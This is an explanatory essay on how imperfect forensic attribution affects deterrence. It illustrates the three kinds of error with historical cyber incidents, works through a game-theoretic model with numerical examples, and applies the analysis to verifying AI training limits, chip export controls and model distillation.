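# When Sharper Forensic Attribution Strengthens or Weakens Deterrence

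## Deterrence, attribution and the three kinds of error

Deterrence by punishment means trying to prevent a harmful act by threatening to punish whoever commits it. A state, company or person considering the act compares the likely gain with the likely loss, and holds back if the loss looks larger. Criminal law rests partly on this logic, as did Cold War nuclear strategy. In deterrence by denial, the target instead makes itself so hard to harm that an attempt looks futile.

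For a long time, the main doubt about threats of punishment was their credibility, meaning whether a state would really retaliate. The attacker's identity was seldom in question until computer networks made attackers harder to identify. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address", whereas a computer virus generally does not (quoted in Good Authority, a political science website).

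Attribution means establishing from evidence whether a violation occurred and who committed it. A violation is the act that the threat is meant to prevent. The defender is the party that suffers the violation, sees the evidence and decides whether to punish, and a suspect is any actor who could have committed it, guilty or not. A defender that cannot tell the suspects apart has no good target. In the early 2000s, hackers broke into a series of US military networks, in an episode later known as Titan Rain, and took Army helicopter specifications and the Air Force's flight-planning software. The United States did not retaliate. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could also have been rogue Chinese civilians or another state posing as China. Retaliating against an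 innocent party would itself have done harm and might have started a new conflict.

### False alarms, missed violations and misidentification

The signal is everything the defender observes that bears on whether a violation occurred and who did it. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, the game theorists Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) sorted the ways a signal can mislead into three kinds and matched each to real incidents.

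A false alarm is evidence of a violation when none took place. In August 2018 the security firm Lookout and the hosting service DigitalOcean warned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, about a live website that imitated the login page of its voter database. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) reports that the committee and its database contractor concluded that the site was a nearly complete phishing attempt, a trick to make officials give up their passwords, and that the committee alerted federal law enforcement. Russian hackers had penetrated DNC computers two years earlier, and this looked like another Russian attack. But the account behind the page belonged to a contractor whom the Michigan Democrats had hired to test the party's security. The DNC's security chief, Bob Lord, announced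 the incident on a Wednesday and had to correct the record the next day, according to *DNC says attempted cyberattack wasn't Russia. It was a test from Michigan* (MPR News, 2018). The technical observations were accurate, since the fake page existed and copied the real one, but the inference that somebody hostile had made it was wrong.

A missed violation leaves the defender with no sign that anything happened. Baliga and colleagues call this detection failure, and their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. According to The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), the United States and Israel developed the worm, and when centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008, the Iranians could not work out why. The code recorded the plant's normal operations for weeks, and during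 an attack it sent signals to the control room indicating that all was well. One planner recalled that the Iranians were expected to "blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence".

The broken centrifuges were in plain view, but this model often broke anyway, as the Institute for Science and International Security observed in December 2010, although the roughly 1,000 that Iran replaced around the end of 2009 were more than even that record would suggest. The sabotage stayed secret until the summer of 2010, when a programming error let the worm escape onto the internet and outside security researchers began to study it. They worked out from the code how the worm operated, but not who was responsible. A defender can therefore detect a violation without being able to identify the culprit.

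Misidentification occurs when evidence of a real violation points to the wrong suspect. In February 1998, intruders compromised at least 11 US Defense Department systems, all unclassified, as some 2,000 Marines were deploying to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Investigators traced the intruders to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the only gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reports that Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre warned President Clinton that a real cyber war might be starting, and that Iraq could be behind it. Baliga and colleagues write that the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. After three weeks, the investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, identified the intruders as two teenagers in California, guided by an older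 teenager in Israel.

The three errors damage deterrence in different ways. A missed violation lets a guilty party escape, a false alarm exposes an innocent one to punishment, and misidentification can do both. Reducing one error can also increase another. A security team that treats every odd login page as an attack will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. The defender doesn't always find out which error it has made, or whether it made one. When a worm reached US war-planning materials in 2008, Russian foreign intelligence was the prime suspect, but some analysts thought the worm so unsophisticated that it might have arrived without malicious intent. Baliga and his co-authors cite that case in The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* and say only that it "may" have been a false alarm.

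### The common view and its arithmetic

Officials who argue for better attribution have usually treated it as a single quantity, of which more is better. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech to business executives in New York, US secretary of defense Leon Panetta (2012) said that adversaries would be "far less likely to hit us" if they knew that the United States could link them to an attack, or that the attack would fail against strong defences. He said that his department had spent two years investing in forensics and was seeing the returns, and that potential aggressors should know the country could locate them and hold them accountable. Most press coverage focused on his warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", but a commentator at Lawfare, a national security law site, thought the speech mattered mainly for this message about deterrence.

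Three years later, *The Department of Defense Cyber Strategy* called attribution "a fundamental part of an effective cyber deterrence strategy", on the grounds that anonymity enables malicious activity. The department wrote that attribution could help dissuade attackers from acting. As an example, it cited the Justice Department's indictment of five members of China's People's Liberation Army for stealing US intellectual property, which was meant partly to deter further espionage.

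Behind both statements stands a simple multiplication:

expected penalty = penalty × probability of correct blame

A suspect goes ahead with a violation if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Conspiring to violate the US Export Control Reform Act, a charge that prosecutors have brought over shipments of AI servers to China, carries up to 20 years in prison, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. A smuggler who would receive the full 20 years if convicted, and who puts the chance of conviction at 1 in 20, faces an expected sentence of one year. If better forensics raise that chance to 1 in 4, the expected sentence rises to five years without any change in the law.

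This reasoning explains well enough why poor attribution weakens deterrence, but it leaves out two things. First, defenders sometimes punish innocent suspects by mistake, and a suspect who may be punished anyway has less reason to stay innocent. Second, the probability of correct blame depends on the people who judge the evidence as well as on the forensic instruments. Someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on, and factors other than the evidence affect that decision.

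### From suspicion to probability of guilt

A defender usually has a prior suspicion, based on what it knows about the suspects' motives and past conduct, and revises it when evidence comes in. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for calculating the revised suspicion.

Suppose a defender knows that one of two states, A or B, has broken into its network. Based on the two states' records, it puts the probability at 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B. Investigators then find that the intrusion came through servers in B. This trace appears in 90 percent of intrusions by B's hackers and 20 percent of those by A's hackers, who sometimes route their traffic through B as a disguise.

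Now imagine 100 such intrusions. A commits 80 of them and leaves the trace in 16. B commits 20 and leaves the trace in 18. The trace therefore turns up in 34 cases, and B is guilty in 18 of those, or 53 percent. As a formula:

P(B guilty | trace) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

The trace is four and a half times as likely if B is guilty as if A is, which makes it fairly strong evidence against B. But A was much more suspect at the outset, so the defender now considers the two about equally likely to be guilty. The defender acts only if the probability of guilt reaches its punishment threshold, the lowest probability at which it is willing to punish. If that threshold is 70 percent, it does not punish B.

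If the defender had started out thinking A and B equally likely culprits, the same trace would have appeared in 10 of A's 50 intrusions and 45 of B's 50. The probability of B's guilt would then have been 45 in 55, or 82 percent, and the defender would have punished B on the same forensic evidence. Baliga and colleagues conclude more generally that attribution is partly technical and partly strategic, because the probability of guilt depends on the signal and on what the defender believes about how each adversary behaves.

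The same calculation can include false alarms. The defender adds "nobody" to the list of possible culprits, gives it a starting probability, and asks how often the evidence would appear if no violation had taken place.

Solar Sunrise looks much like this calculation gone wrong. The confrontation in the Gulf gave US officials a strong prior suspicion of Iraq, and the Emirnet connection seemed to confirm it. But a hacker anywhere could route traffic through the Emirates, so the trace was weaker evidence than it appeared. Perhaps a worse problem was that Bayes' rule only divides probability among the suspects the defender has considered, and a suspect who starts at zero stays at zero whatever the investigators find. The teenagers in northern California who were involved were not obvious suspects.

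### What states and firms want to deter in AI

Governments and companies now face the same problem with artificial intelligence. For example, some of them would like to deter training runs, the large computations that produce new models, that breach an agreed limit or are hidden from inspectors. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain development of the most advanced models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods the two countries might use to check each other's compliance with a slowdown, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) looks for warnings in the nuclear test-ban diplomacy of the early 1960s. These are still largely plans for rules that do not exist yet.

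The United States restricts exports of AI chips and prosecutes people for evading the controls. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with secretly diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, Fortune (2026) reported. Prosecutors say the accused placed orders through a front company in Southeast Asia. They also allege that the accused repeatedly deceived corporate compliance staff and US export authorities with the help of "dummy servers", according to Rubenfeld (2026) in *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges*. If the allegations are true, the accused deliberately caused a missed violation, much as Stuxnet's designers did by sending reassuring signals to the control room. Federal authorities have since arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth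 more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

Firms also want to stop rivals from covertly copying their models. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies wrote that the companies reached those models partly through a grey market of proxies, which made the requests harder to trace. Reuters separately reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train domestic ones (*China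 taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026).

Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The ministry's spokesperson also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. The two governments therefore disagree about whether there was a violation at all, and better tracing alone cannot settle that disagreement.

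The last concern is that people will use finished models to do harm, for example to commit cyberattacks. josefely lists this concern among the reasons people give for wanting AI development to slow down.

Investigators could use several kinds of forensic evidence to attribute these acts. Compute records are logs and physical traces of who ran how much computation on which chips, and when. Model fingerprints are distinctive patterns in a model's behaviour or parameters that help an investigator judge whether another model derives from it. Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's text, images or other output so that a detector can later identify its source.

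Baliga and colleagues proved that, in their model of cyberattacks, some improvements in attribution deter attacks, while others leave the defender with more attacks than before. The simple multiplication leaves out the second kind, because it implies that progress on any of these tools should deter. Which improvements in evidence reduce violations, and which increase them?

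## How evidence changes a violator's incentives

Evidence deters a suspect only if they are more likely to be punished after violating than after holding back. Baliga and colleagues built this comparison into their model, in which a defender with imperfect evidence must decide whether punishment is worth the risk of harming an innocent party.

### The model

There is one defender and any number of suspects. Chance gives at most one suspect an opportunity to violate, and that suspect either takes it or lets it pass. The defender then observes a signal and decides whom to punish, if anyone.

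One possible signal is "business as usual", which the defender sees when nothing has happened and also when it has missed a violation. Every other signal is an alarm, and each alarm is at least as likely after a violation as when nothing has happened. In a cyberattack, the signal might include which systems the intruder targeted, where the servers were located, and the language and style of any malicious code.

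A suspect gains x from violating and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. This loss is the unit of measurement, so a gain of 1/3 is a third as large as the loss from punishment. The defender loses K from a violation. It gains y from punishing the guilty party, perhaps because punishment disrupts an ongoing attack, builds a reputation or satisfies a desire for revenge. If it punishes an innocent suspect, it loses an extra 1. With a single suspect, the outcomes are as follows.

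| | Defender does not punish | Defender punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect violates | Suspect: x; defender: −K | Suspect: x − 1; defender: −K + y |
| Suspect does not violate | Suspect: 0; defender: 0 | Suspect: −1; defender: y − 1 |

Since y is less than 1, punishing an innocent suspect always leaves the defender worse off. K is larger than y, so the defender would rather avoid a violation than suffer one and punish it.

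A suspect knows its own gain, and the defender knows how much it values punishing the right suspect, but each knows only the likely range of the other's value. Gains differ because retaliation would hurt some suspects more than others. Baliga and colleagues suggest, for example, that North Korea may be more aggressive in cyberspace than the United States because North Korea has no vulnerable technology sector for a victim to disrupt in return.

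### Three formulas

A suspect that violates gets x, minus the chance that the defender then punishes it. A suspect that holds back gets nothing, minus the chance that the defender punishes it anyway after a false alarm. It violates if x is greater than the difference between those two chances, which is the punishment gap:

punishment gap = sum over all signals s of [P(s | suspect violates) − P(s | nobody violates)] × r(s)

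Here r(s) is the probability that the defender punishes this suspect after seeing signal s. For each signal, the formula multiplies r(s) by the amount a violation raises the signal's probability. A signal adds nothing to the gap if the defender never acts on it, however informative it is, or if it is equally likely with and without a violation, however often the defender acts on it. The simple multiplication omits both the subtraction and r(s).

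The probability of guilt after a signal comes from Bayes' rule:

P(i guilty | s) = q(i) × P(s | i violates) / P(s)

q(i) is the probability, before any signal arrives, that suspect i has had an opportunity to violate and taken it. P(s) is the total probability of signal s, counting violations by every suspect as well as periods in which nobody violates. In the earlier example of the two states, the prior suspicion was a fixed number based on past records. Here it is the rate at which the suspect actually violates, which depends on how the suspect expects the defender to respond.

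The remaining formula is the defender's punishment threshold. Punishing suspect i brings y and costs 1 if the suspect is innocent, so its expected value is y minus the probability of innocence. The defender therefore punishes if

P(i guilty | s) > 1 − y

A defender with y = 0.3 has the 70 percent threshold from the earlier example. If y is below 0.5, the threshold is above 50 percent, and the defender never punishes two suspects for the same violation because at most one of them can be more than 50 percent likely to have committed it.

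The formulas depend on one another. Violation rates affect the probability of guilt, which determines whether the defender punishes. That decision sets the punishment gap, which determines the violation rates. An equilibrium is a set of violation and punishment rates at which no party could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Baliga and colleagues proved that their model always has exactly one equilibrium.

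### One suspect and one alarm

The simplest case has one suspect, which always has an opportunity to violate, and one kind of alarm. The alarm sounds in 3/4 of violations and 1/4 of quiet periods. Violating is worth 1/3 to the suspect. Correct punishment is worth 1/2 to the defender, so the defender's threshold is also 1/2.

Suppose the defender punished the suspect after every alarm. The suspect would face punishment with probability 3/4 if it violated and 1/4 if it did not. That increase of 1/2 is larger than its gain of 1/3, so it would never violate. But then every alarm would be false, and the defender would not want to punish. If the defender instead ignored every alarm, violating would not raise the probability of punishment, so the suspect would always violate. Every alarm would then be genuine, and the defender would want to punish after each one.

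Neither policy can last, so both sides have to be unpredictable. A side randomizes between two actions only if they are worth the same to it, because otherwise it would always choose the better one. This indifference condition gives one equation for each side.

Let p be the probability that the suspect violates. After an alarm, the probability of guilt is

(3/4 × p) / (3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p)) = 3p / (1 + 2p)

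The defender is indifferent when this equals its threshold of 1/2. Then 6p = 1 + 2p, and p = 1/4.

Let r be the probability that the defender punishes an alarm. The suspect is indifferent when the punishment gap equals its gain:

(3/4 − 1/4) × r = 1/3

This gives r = 2/3. In equilibrium the suspect violates a quarter of the time, and the defender punishes two alarms out of three.

A count over 160 periods confirms the result. The suspect violates in 40 periods, setting off 30 alarms. It does not violate in the other 120, but these produce 30 false alarms. Half of all alarms are therefore genuine, which is exactly the defender's threshold. The defender punishes after 40 of the 60 alarms, 20 times correctly and 20 times wrongly. Only 10 of the 100 periods without an alarm contain a violation, so the defender has no reason to punish in those periods. The suspect faces punishment with probability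 1/2 if it violates and 1/6 if it does not, and its expected payoff is −1/6 either way.

The suspect violates just often enough to leave the defender indifferent between punishing an alarm and ignoring it, so its violation rate does not depend on its own gain from violating. If that gain rose from 1/3 to 0.4, the defender would punish 80 percent of alarms instead of 67 percent, but the suspect would still violate a quarter of the time. If the suspect violated more often, most alarms would be genuine, the defender would punish all of them, and the suspect would no longer benefit from violating. If it violated less often, most alarms would be false, the defender would stop punishing, and the suspect would benefit from violating again.

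The defender's own stakes do affect the violation rate. If correct punishment were worth only 1/4 to the defender, its threshold would rise to 3/4, and the suspect could violate half the time before the defender became willing to punish. Even if the defender punished every time this alarm sounded, the gap would be only 1/2, so a suspect with a larger gain would always violate.

With perfect evidence the gap would be 1, and a suspect with a gain of 1/3 would never violate, so errors in the evidence account for all the violations in the example. The errors also cancel out the value of punishment to the defender, which gains exactly as much from its 20 correct punishments as it loses from its 20 mistaken ones. Its expected loss is therefore K/4 per period, the loss from a violation times the frequency of violations.

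This can describe real behaviour even if nobody deliberately randomises. In the full model, the suspect's gain varies from one opportunity to the next, and the suspect violates only when the gain is high enough. This looks like chance to a defender that cannot see the gain. Baliga and colleagues note that r can also be read as the severity of the response, so that r = 2/3 means a moderate punishment after every alarm.

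The one-suspect case belongs to an older family of models called inspection games, in which an inspector decides from imperfect evidence whether to accuse someone of breaking a rule. Baliga and colleagues mention a 1989 article by the political scientist George Tsebelis with a similar equilibrium. In his model, the police cannot commit to working hard, so they work only some of the time, and criminals break the law only some of the time.

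### The dispute over wrongful conviction

Legal scholars had been arguing about the punishment gap for decades, in the context of courts that convict the wrong people. The usual starting point is a 1986 article by the economist Ivan Png. As Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out the argument, a wrongful acquittal makes crime more attractive and a wrongful conviction makes honesty less attractive. A person who cares only about the expected sum of money commits a crime if

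gain > fine × (1 − probability of wrongful acquittal − probability of wrongful conviction)

Both errors reduce the right-hand side equally, so convicting one more innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting one more guilty person. The same is true of the baseline alarm, which misses a quarter of violations and sounds falsely in a quarter of quiet periods. If the defender punishes every alarm, committing a violation raises the chance of punishment by 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

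Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that this argument treats two different mistakes as one. A court may be wrong about whether an act took place or about who committed it. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Lando (2004) illustrated the difference with speeding. A faulty speed camera can cause a driver who kept to the limit to be fined, which reduces the incentive to obey the law. A police photograph with a hard-to-read number plate can cause a driver to be fined for somebody else's speeding. But this can happen to drivers whether or not they speed, so it doesn't give anyone a reason to speed.

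Here, a mistake about the act is called a false alarm, and a mistake about identity is called misidentification. In *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) illustrate the two positions with numbers before rejecting Lando's. Suppose a guilty person has a 50 percent chance of conviction and the fine is $50. The expected fine is $25, so a crime pays only if it brings in more than $25. If innocent people have a 10 percent chance of conviction for crimes that never happened, staying honest has an expected cost of $5, and the threshold falls to $20. If the 10 percent chance instead comes from other people's crimes, the guilty bear the same $5 expected cost as the innocent, and the threshold returns to $25.

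Garoupa and Rizzolli replied that Lando had left out the real offender. When a court convicts the wrong person of a robbery, the robber goes free. If mistakes of identity give everyone a 10 percent chance of conviction, they argued, the chance of correctly convicting an offender must fall, for example from 50 to 40 percent. Crimes worth more than $20 to the offender are then profitable, as in Png's case.

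Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the real offender would otherwise have been convicted. A wrongful conviction benefits the offender if it replaces a correct one, but not if the police would never have solved the case. Garoupa and Rizzolli in effect assume that each wrongful conviction prevents a correct one. Lando had already considered that a wrongful conviction might end an investigation, and judged the effect small. Even if wrongful convictions amounted to 10 percent of offences, and 30 percent of those investigations would otherwise have found the offender, eliminating them all would raise the chance of catching an offender by only three percentage points.

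In *How does the probability of wrongful conviction affect the standard of proof?*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2017) assumed that a guilty person may escape either because the court convicts someone else or because it convicts nobody. In their model, mistakes of identity do not change how much a person must gain for crime to be worthwhile, though each crime exposes the whole population to a risk of undeserved punishment. Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, also argued that mistakes of identity do not in themselves lower deterrence. A year earlier, in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, Mungan (2017) had written that the field had no consensus and that both sides had overlooked a problem, namely that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful.

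The formula for the punishment gap compares a violation by the suspect with a period in which nobody violates, so Lando is right that the chance of being blamed for another party's act does not affect the gap. But when a suspect's own violation produces evidence against somebody else, the suspect is less likely to be punished for it and the gap narrows, as Garoupa and Rizzolli describe. The size of this effect depends on how often the defender would otherwise have found the culprit.

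In Baliga and colleagues' model, evidence also affects the defender's willingness to punish, because the defender cares whether it punishes the right party. They contrast this with the traditional approach in law and economics, in which the court commits to a rule in advance and, once a case is before it, does not care whether it convicts the innocent or the guilty. A defender that fears punishing the wrong party becomes reluctant to punish when misidentification is common. Because alarms are more likely after a violation than without one, less punishment after an alarm narrows the gap between the punishment a party expects if it commits a violation and the punishment it expects if it does not.

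Lower accuracy can abruptly eliminate the risk of punishment. Suppose two suspects are equally likely to have committed a violation, there are no false alarms, and the defender punishes a suspect only if the probability of guilt is at least 70 percent. If the evidence points to the right suspect 80 percent of the time, the defender punishes whomever it points to, and a violator faces an 80 percent chance of punishment. If accuracy falls to 60 percent, the probability of guilt is below the threshold, so the defender punishes nobody. The violator's chance of punishment is then zero, rather than the 60 percent given by simple multiplication.

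Courts show a milder form of this reluctance. Sarel (2020) argues in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?* that judges who dislike punishing the innocent can respond to doubt by convicting but giving a lighter sentence. In US data, Sarel found that defendants who were later exonerated had received lower sentences than other convicts. Among the exonerated, sentences were higher when there was more incriminating evidence, such as false confessions or misleading forensic findings. Exonerations reveal only some wrongful convictions, so the comparison is indirect, but it fits the idea that punishers are harsher when guilt seems more likely. Lighter sentences for the wrongly convicted can even help deterrence, because they reduce the punishment people can expect despite obeying the law. However, Sarel notes that judges' aversions also change how readily they convict,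 which may offset this benefit.

### What the model assumes

Baliga and colleagues assume that punishment is credible once guilt is clear. In their model, y is never negative, so a defender that is certain who attacked it never loses by retaliating. They assume this to separate the effects of poor attribution from the older problem of whether a state would carry out its threats at all. In practice, a government may know who attacked it and still do nothing because it fears escalation or has no suitable response, in which case better evidence would change little.

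The defender also decides whether to punish after it sees the signal, without having committed to a rule. In the baseline, a defender that could commit to punishing slightly more than two-thirds of alarms would stop violations altogether, because the gap would exceed the suspect's gain. But every alarm would then be false, and without a binding rule the defender would not carry out the punishment.

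In the model, at most one suspect can violate at a time, and an opportunity that one suspect declines does not pass to another. Baliga and colleagues justify the limit to one violator by assuming that opportunities arrive independently at random moments, so two never coincide exactly. The results also hold for simultaneous violations if their harms add up and each produces its own separate signal. Opportunities that pass from one suspect to another are harder to fit into the model. In Lando's example, a known mugger sees a lone stranger in a dangerous neighbourhood. If the mugger holds back, somebody else may rob the stranger, and the police may still suspect the mugger. Misidentification then does reduce the reward for restraint. Lando thought the effect small in ordinary crime. With ten other possible suspects, a 10 percent chance of a wrongful conviction and a 50 percent chance that somebody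 else commits the robbery, the mugger's added risk is about half a percent. The risk would be larger with only two or three plausible culprits.

The choice to violate is all or nothing, whereas a driver can stay well below the speed limit to guard against a faulty camera. When people can adjust their behaviour by degrees, false alarms sometimes make them more cautious than the law requires. Lando notes that earlier work on legal uncertainty found this response likely unless the errors are so large that careful behaviour barely reduces the risk of being penalised.

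Finally, suspects know how good the defender's evidence is. If a defender improved its forensics in secret, suspects would behave as before and the defender would punish more accurately, so the defender could only benefit. Baliga and colleagues consider complete ignorance unrealistic, and expect the same effects if suspects have only an imperfect idea of the defender's capabilities. Officials who advertise their forensic progress to deter attacks, as Panetta did, make it even more likely that suspects will adjust to it.

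## Improvements in evidence that strengthen deterrence

When suspects learn that a defender's evidence has improved, they change how often they violate, which changes what the defender can infer from each alarm. Baliga and colleagues found a way to predict whether this process ends with fewer violations, and used it to identify four kinds of improvement that never increase violations.

### The general condition

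To apply their test, Theorem 2, one holds every suspect's violation rate at its old level, works out whom the defender would punish after each signal under the new evidence, and recalculates each suspect's punishment gap. If no gap has narrowed, no suspect will violate more often once everybody has adjusted. A suspect whose gap has widened will generally violate less.

This is not obvious, because fewer violations make alarms less convincing, which might seem enough to cancel the improvement or even reverse it.

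The proof uses contradiction to rule out a reversal. Suppose some violation rates rose, and take the suspect whose rate rose by the largest proportion. Say A went from 10 to 15 percent while B, which is equally easy to detect, went from 10 to 12. A would then commit 56 percent of violations instead of 50, and fewer alarms would be false. The defender would have more reason to suspect A than at the old rates, so it would punish A at least as often, and A's gap would be at least as wide as before the evidence improved. A would therefore have no reason to violate more often, so no rate can have risen.

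Theorem 3 applies the test to a common kind of change, in which some of A's violations stop producing one signal and start producing another. This never increases violations if the defender was not punishing A after the old signal and was not punishing anyone except A after the new one. The change makes A less suspect after the old signal and the other suspects less suspect after the new one, but the defender was not punishing them in those cases anyway. It also makes A more suspect after the new signal and the others more suspect after the old one, so punishment can only increase.

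### Detecting violations whose author is then clear

In the simplest case, deterrence improves when a defender starts to detect violations it used to mistake for normal events, and punishes only whoever committed them. Baliga and colleagues imagine that Stuxnet had contained a technical feature unique to American cyberattacks. If Iran had learned to look for that feature, the United States would have risked retaliation for sabotage that Iran had blamed on faulty equipment, and Iran would have been no more likely to blame anyone else.

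Suppose Iran retaliates whenever it finds the feature. If it found the feature in 40 percent of American attacks instead of 10 percent, the American punishment gap would widen by 30 percentage points. Some false alarms can remain, but the improvement must not make them more common, a condition Kellogg Insight also includes in its account of the research.

### Violations that are better left unseen

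Suppose that some of a suspect's violations set off an alarm, but the evidence is too weak for the defender to punish that suspect. Theorem 3 implies that deterrence would be at least as strong if the defender never noticed those violations. The suspect escapes punishment either way, so its incentives do not change, but its violations make the alarm harder to interpret when somebody else sets it off. The three theorists wrote of such attacks in The National Interest that "it is better not to detect them at all".

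They illustrate the point with Solar Sunrise, the 1998 intrusions that looked Iraqi but were the work of teenagers. In a hypothetical case, the United States detects 50 intrusions routed through the Gulf, 30 by Iraq and 20 by independent hackers, and retaliates only if it is at least 70 percent sure of the culprit. Each intrusion is 60 percent likely to be Iraq's, so the United States never retaliates and Iraq can attack freely. If the United States overlooked half of the hackers' intrusions, Iraq would be responsible for 30 of the 40 it detected, or 75 percent. Retaliation would become worthwhile, and Iraq would have a reason to hold back. The hackers would be no bolder, since they never faced retaliation.

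The real episode fits this reasoning only partly. According to *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that after about a week officials were convinced the intruders were probably hackers, but could not be sure because of an overseas element. In the model, the defender would have to decide at that point. In the real case, detecting the intrusions gave investigators something to work on, and they continued until the culprits were arrested.

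A more practical objection is that nobody can repair or defend against a violation they have not seen. In the model, the defender loses K from a violation whether or not it notices, so detection is useful only for punishment. But documents published by the National Security Archive show that after Solar Sunrise, US Pacific Command told its personnel to install security patches and not to trust traffic merely because it came from military or government addresses. Hamre told Kozaryn that staff had worked around the clock monitoring and cleaning up the systems, and that the teenagers were "opening doors for other people whose motives aren't as innocent". Patches that kept out the teenagers would also have helped keep out Iraq, which is deterrence by denial.

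The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) reports that the intrusions, together with an exercise the year before, also prompted the US military to set up its first joint task force for cyber warfare, which became fully operational in June 1999. A presentation to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that year listed inadequate intrusion detection among the problems that Solar Sunrise had confirmed.

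Early detection can be even more valuable when two rivals have agreed to stop developing something. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries. If one secretly resumes work, the other can recover its position by restarting its own programme, but only if it finds out in time. In Gan's example, a country that is six months behind when the pause begins would need 12 months to catch up with its halted rival if it resumed immediately, but less than six if it resumed two years later, because computing power keeps growing. Each country also has only one suspect, so overlooking a violation would not make anyone else's easier to attribute.

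A defender can sometimes get this benefit and still detect the intrusions. In the Solar Sunrise example, if investigators learned to recognise the hackers' methods, they could record those intrusions separately instead of letting them set off the alarm that might implicate Iraq. The remaining alarms would then point more clearly to Iraq, and the military could still patch its systems. The case for not detecting intrusions is probably strongest when a defender is deciding where to put new sensors and one option would mostly pick up minor intrusions that the defender could neither attribute nor do much about.

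### Fewer false alarms and better detection

Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence whoever the suspects are. Each alarm becomes stronger evidence of guilt, which makes the defender more willing to punish. A suspect that holds back is also less likely to be punished by mistake, so restraint becomes more attractive. Baliga and colleagues suggest that if the Democratic National Committee made its security tests harder to confuse with real attacks, the United States would be more willing to retaliate after an apparent attack on the committee's servers, which would help deter Russia.

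Better detection also strengthens deterrence if it leaves identification unchanged. Suppose alarms name the right suspect 80 percent of the time, and the defender goes from detecting half of all violations to detecting three-quarters. A violation by any suspect is now one and a half times as likely to set off an alarm. The defender divides suspicion among the suspects as before, but a smaller share of alarms is false, so each alarm is more convincing, unless false alarms rise in the same proportion as detections. The newly detected violations need only be as easy to attribute as those the defender already detected.

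### Two upgrades to the baseline

In the one-suspect baseline, the alarm sounds in 3/4 of violations and 1/4 of quiet periods. The suspect gains 1/3 from violating, the defender's threshold is 1/2, and the suspect violates 25 percent of the time.

Suppose that better forensics halve the false alarms, to 1/8. If the suspect went on violating a quarter of the time, two alarms in three would be genuine and the defender would punish all of them. The punishment gap would be 3/4 − 1/8 = 5/8, far more than the suspect's gain. The suspect therefore violates less, until genuine and false alarms are equally common again:

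3/4 × p = 1/8 × (1 − p), so p = 1/7, or about 14 percent

In 56 periods, the suspect violates 8 times and sets off 6 alarms, while the 48 quiet periods produce 6 false ones.

Now suppose that the defender instead halves its missed violations, so that the alarm sounds in 7/8 of violations and still in 1/4 of quiet periods:

7/8 × p = 1/4 × (1 − p), so p = 2/9, or about 22 percent

By Png's formula for judicial errors, the two upgrades are equally good, because each reduces the sum of the two error rates from 1/2 to 3/8. If the defender punished every alarm, the gap would be 5/8 in both cases. But halving false alarms does far more to make an alarm convincing. Writing d for the share of violations that set off the alarm and f for the share of quiet periods that do,

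d × p = f × (1 − p), so p = f / (d + f) = 1 / (1 + R), where R = d / f

R is the ratio of detections to false alarms. Halving false alarms doubles R from 3 to 6, while halving missed violations raises it only to 3.5.

| Evidence | Detections (d) | False alarms (f) | R | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 25% |
| Missed violations halved | 7/8 | 1/4 | 3.5 | 22% |
| No missed violations | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 20% |
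| False alarms halved | 3/4 | 1/8 | 6 | 14% |

A defender that detected every violation would still face a violation rate of 20 percent. It could reach the same rate by instead cutting false alarms from 25 percent to just under 19. Halving false alarms reduces the defender's expected loss from K/4 to K/7, while halving missed violations reduces it only to 2K/9.

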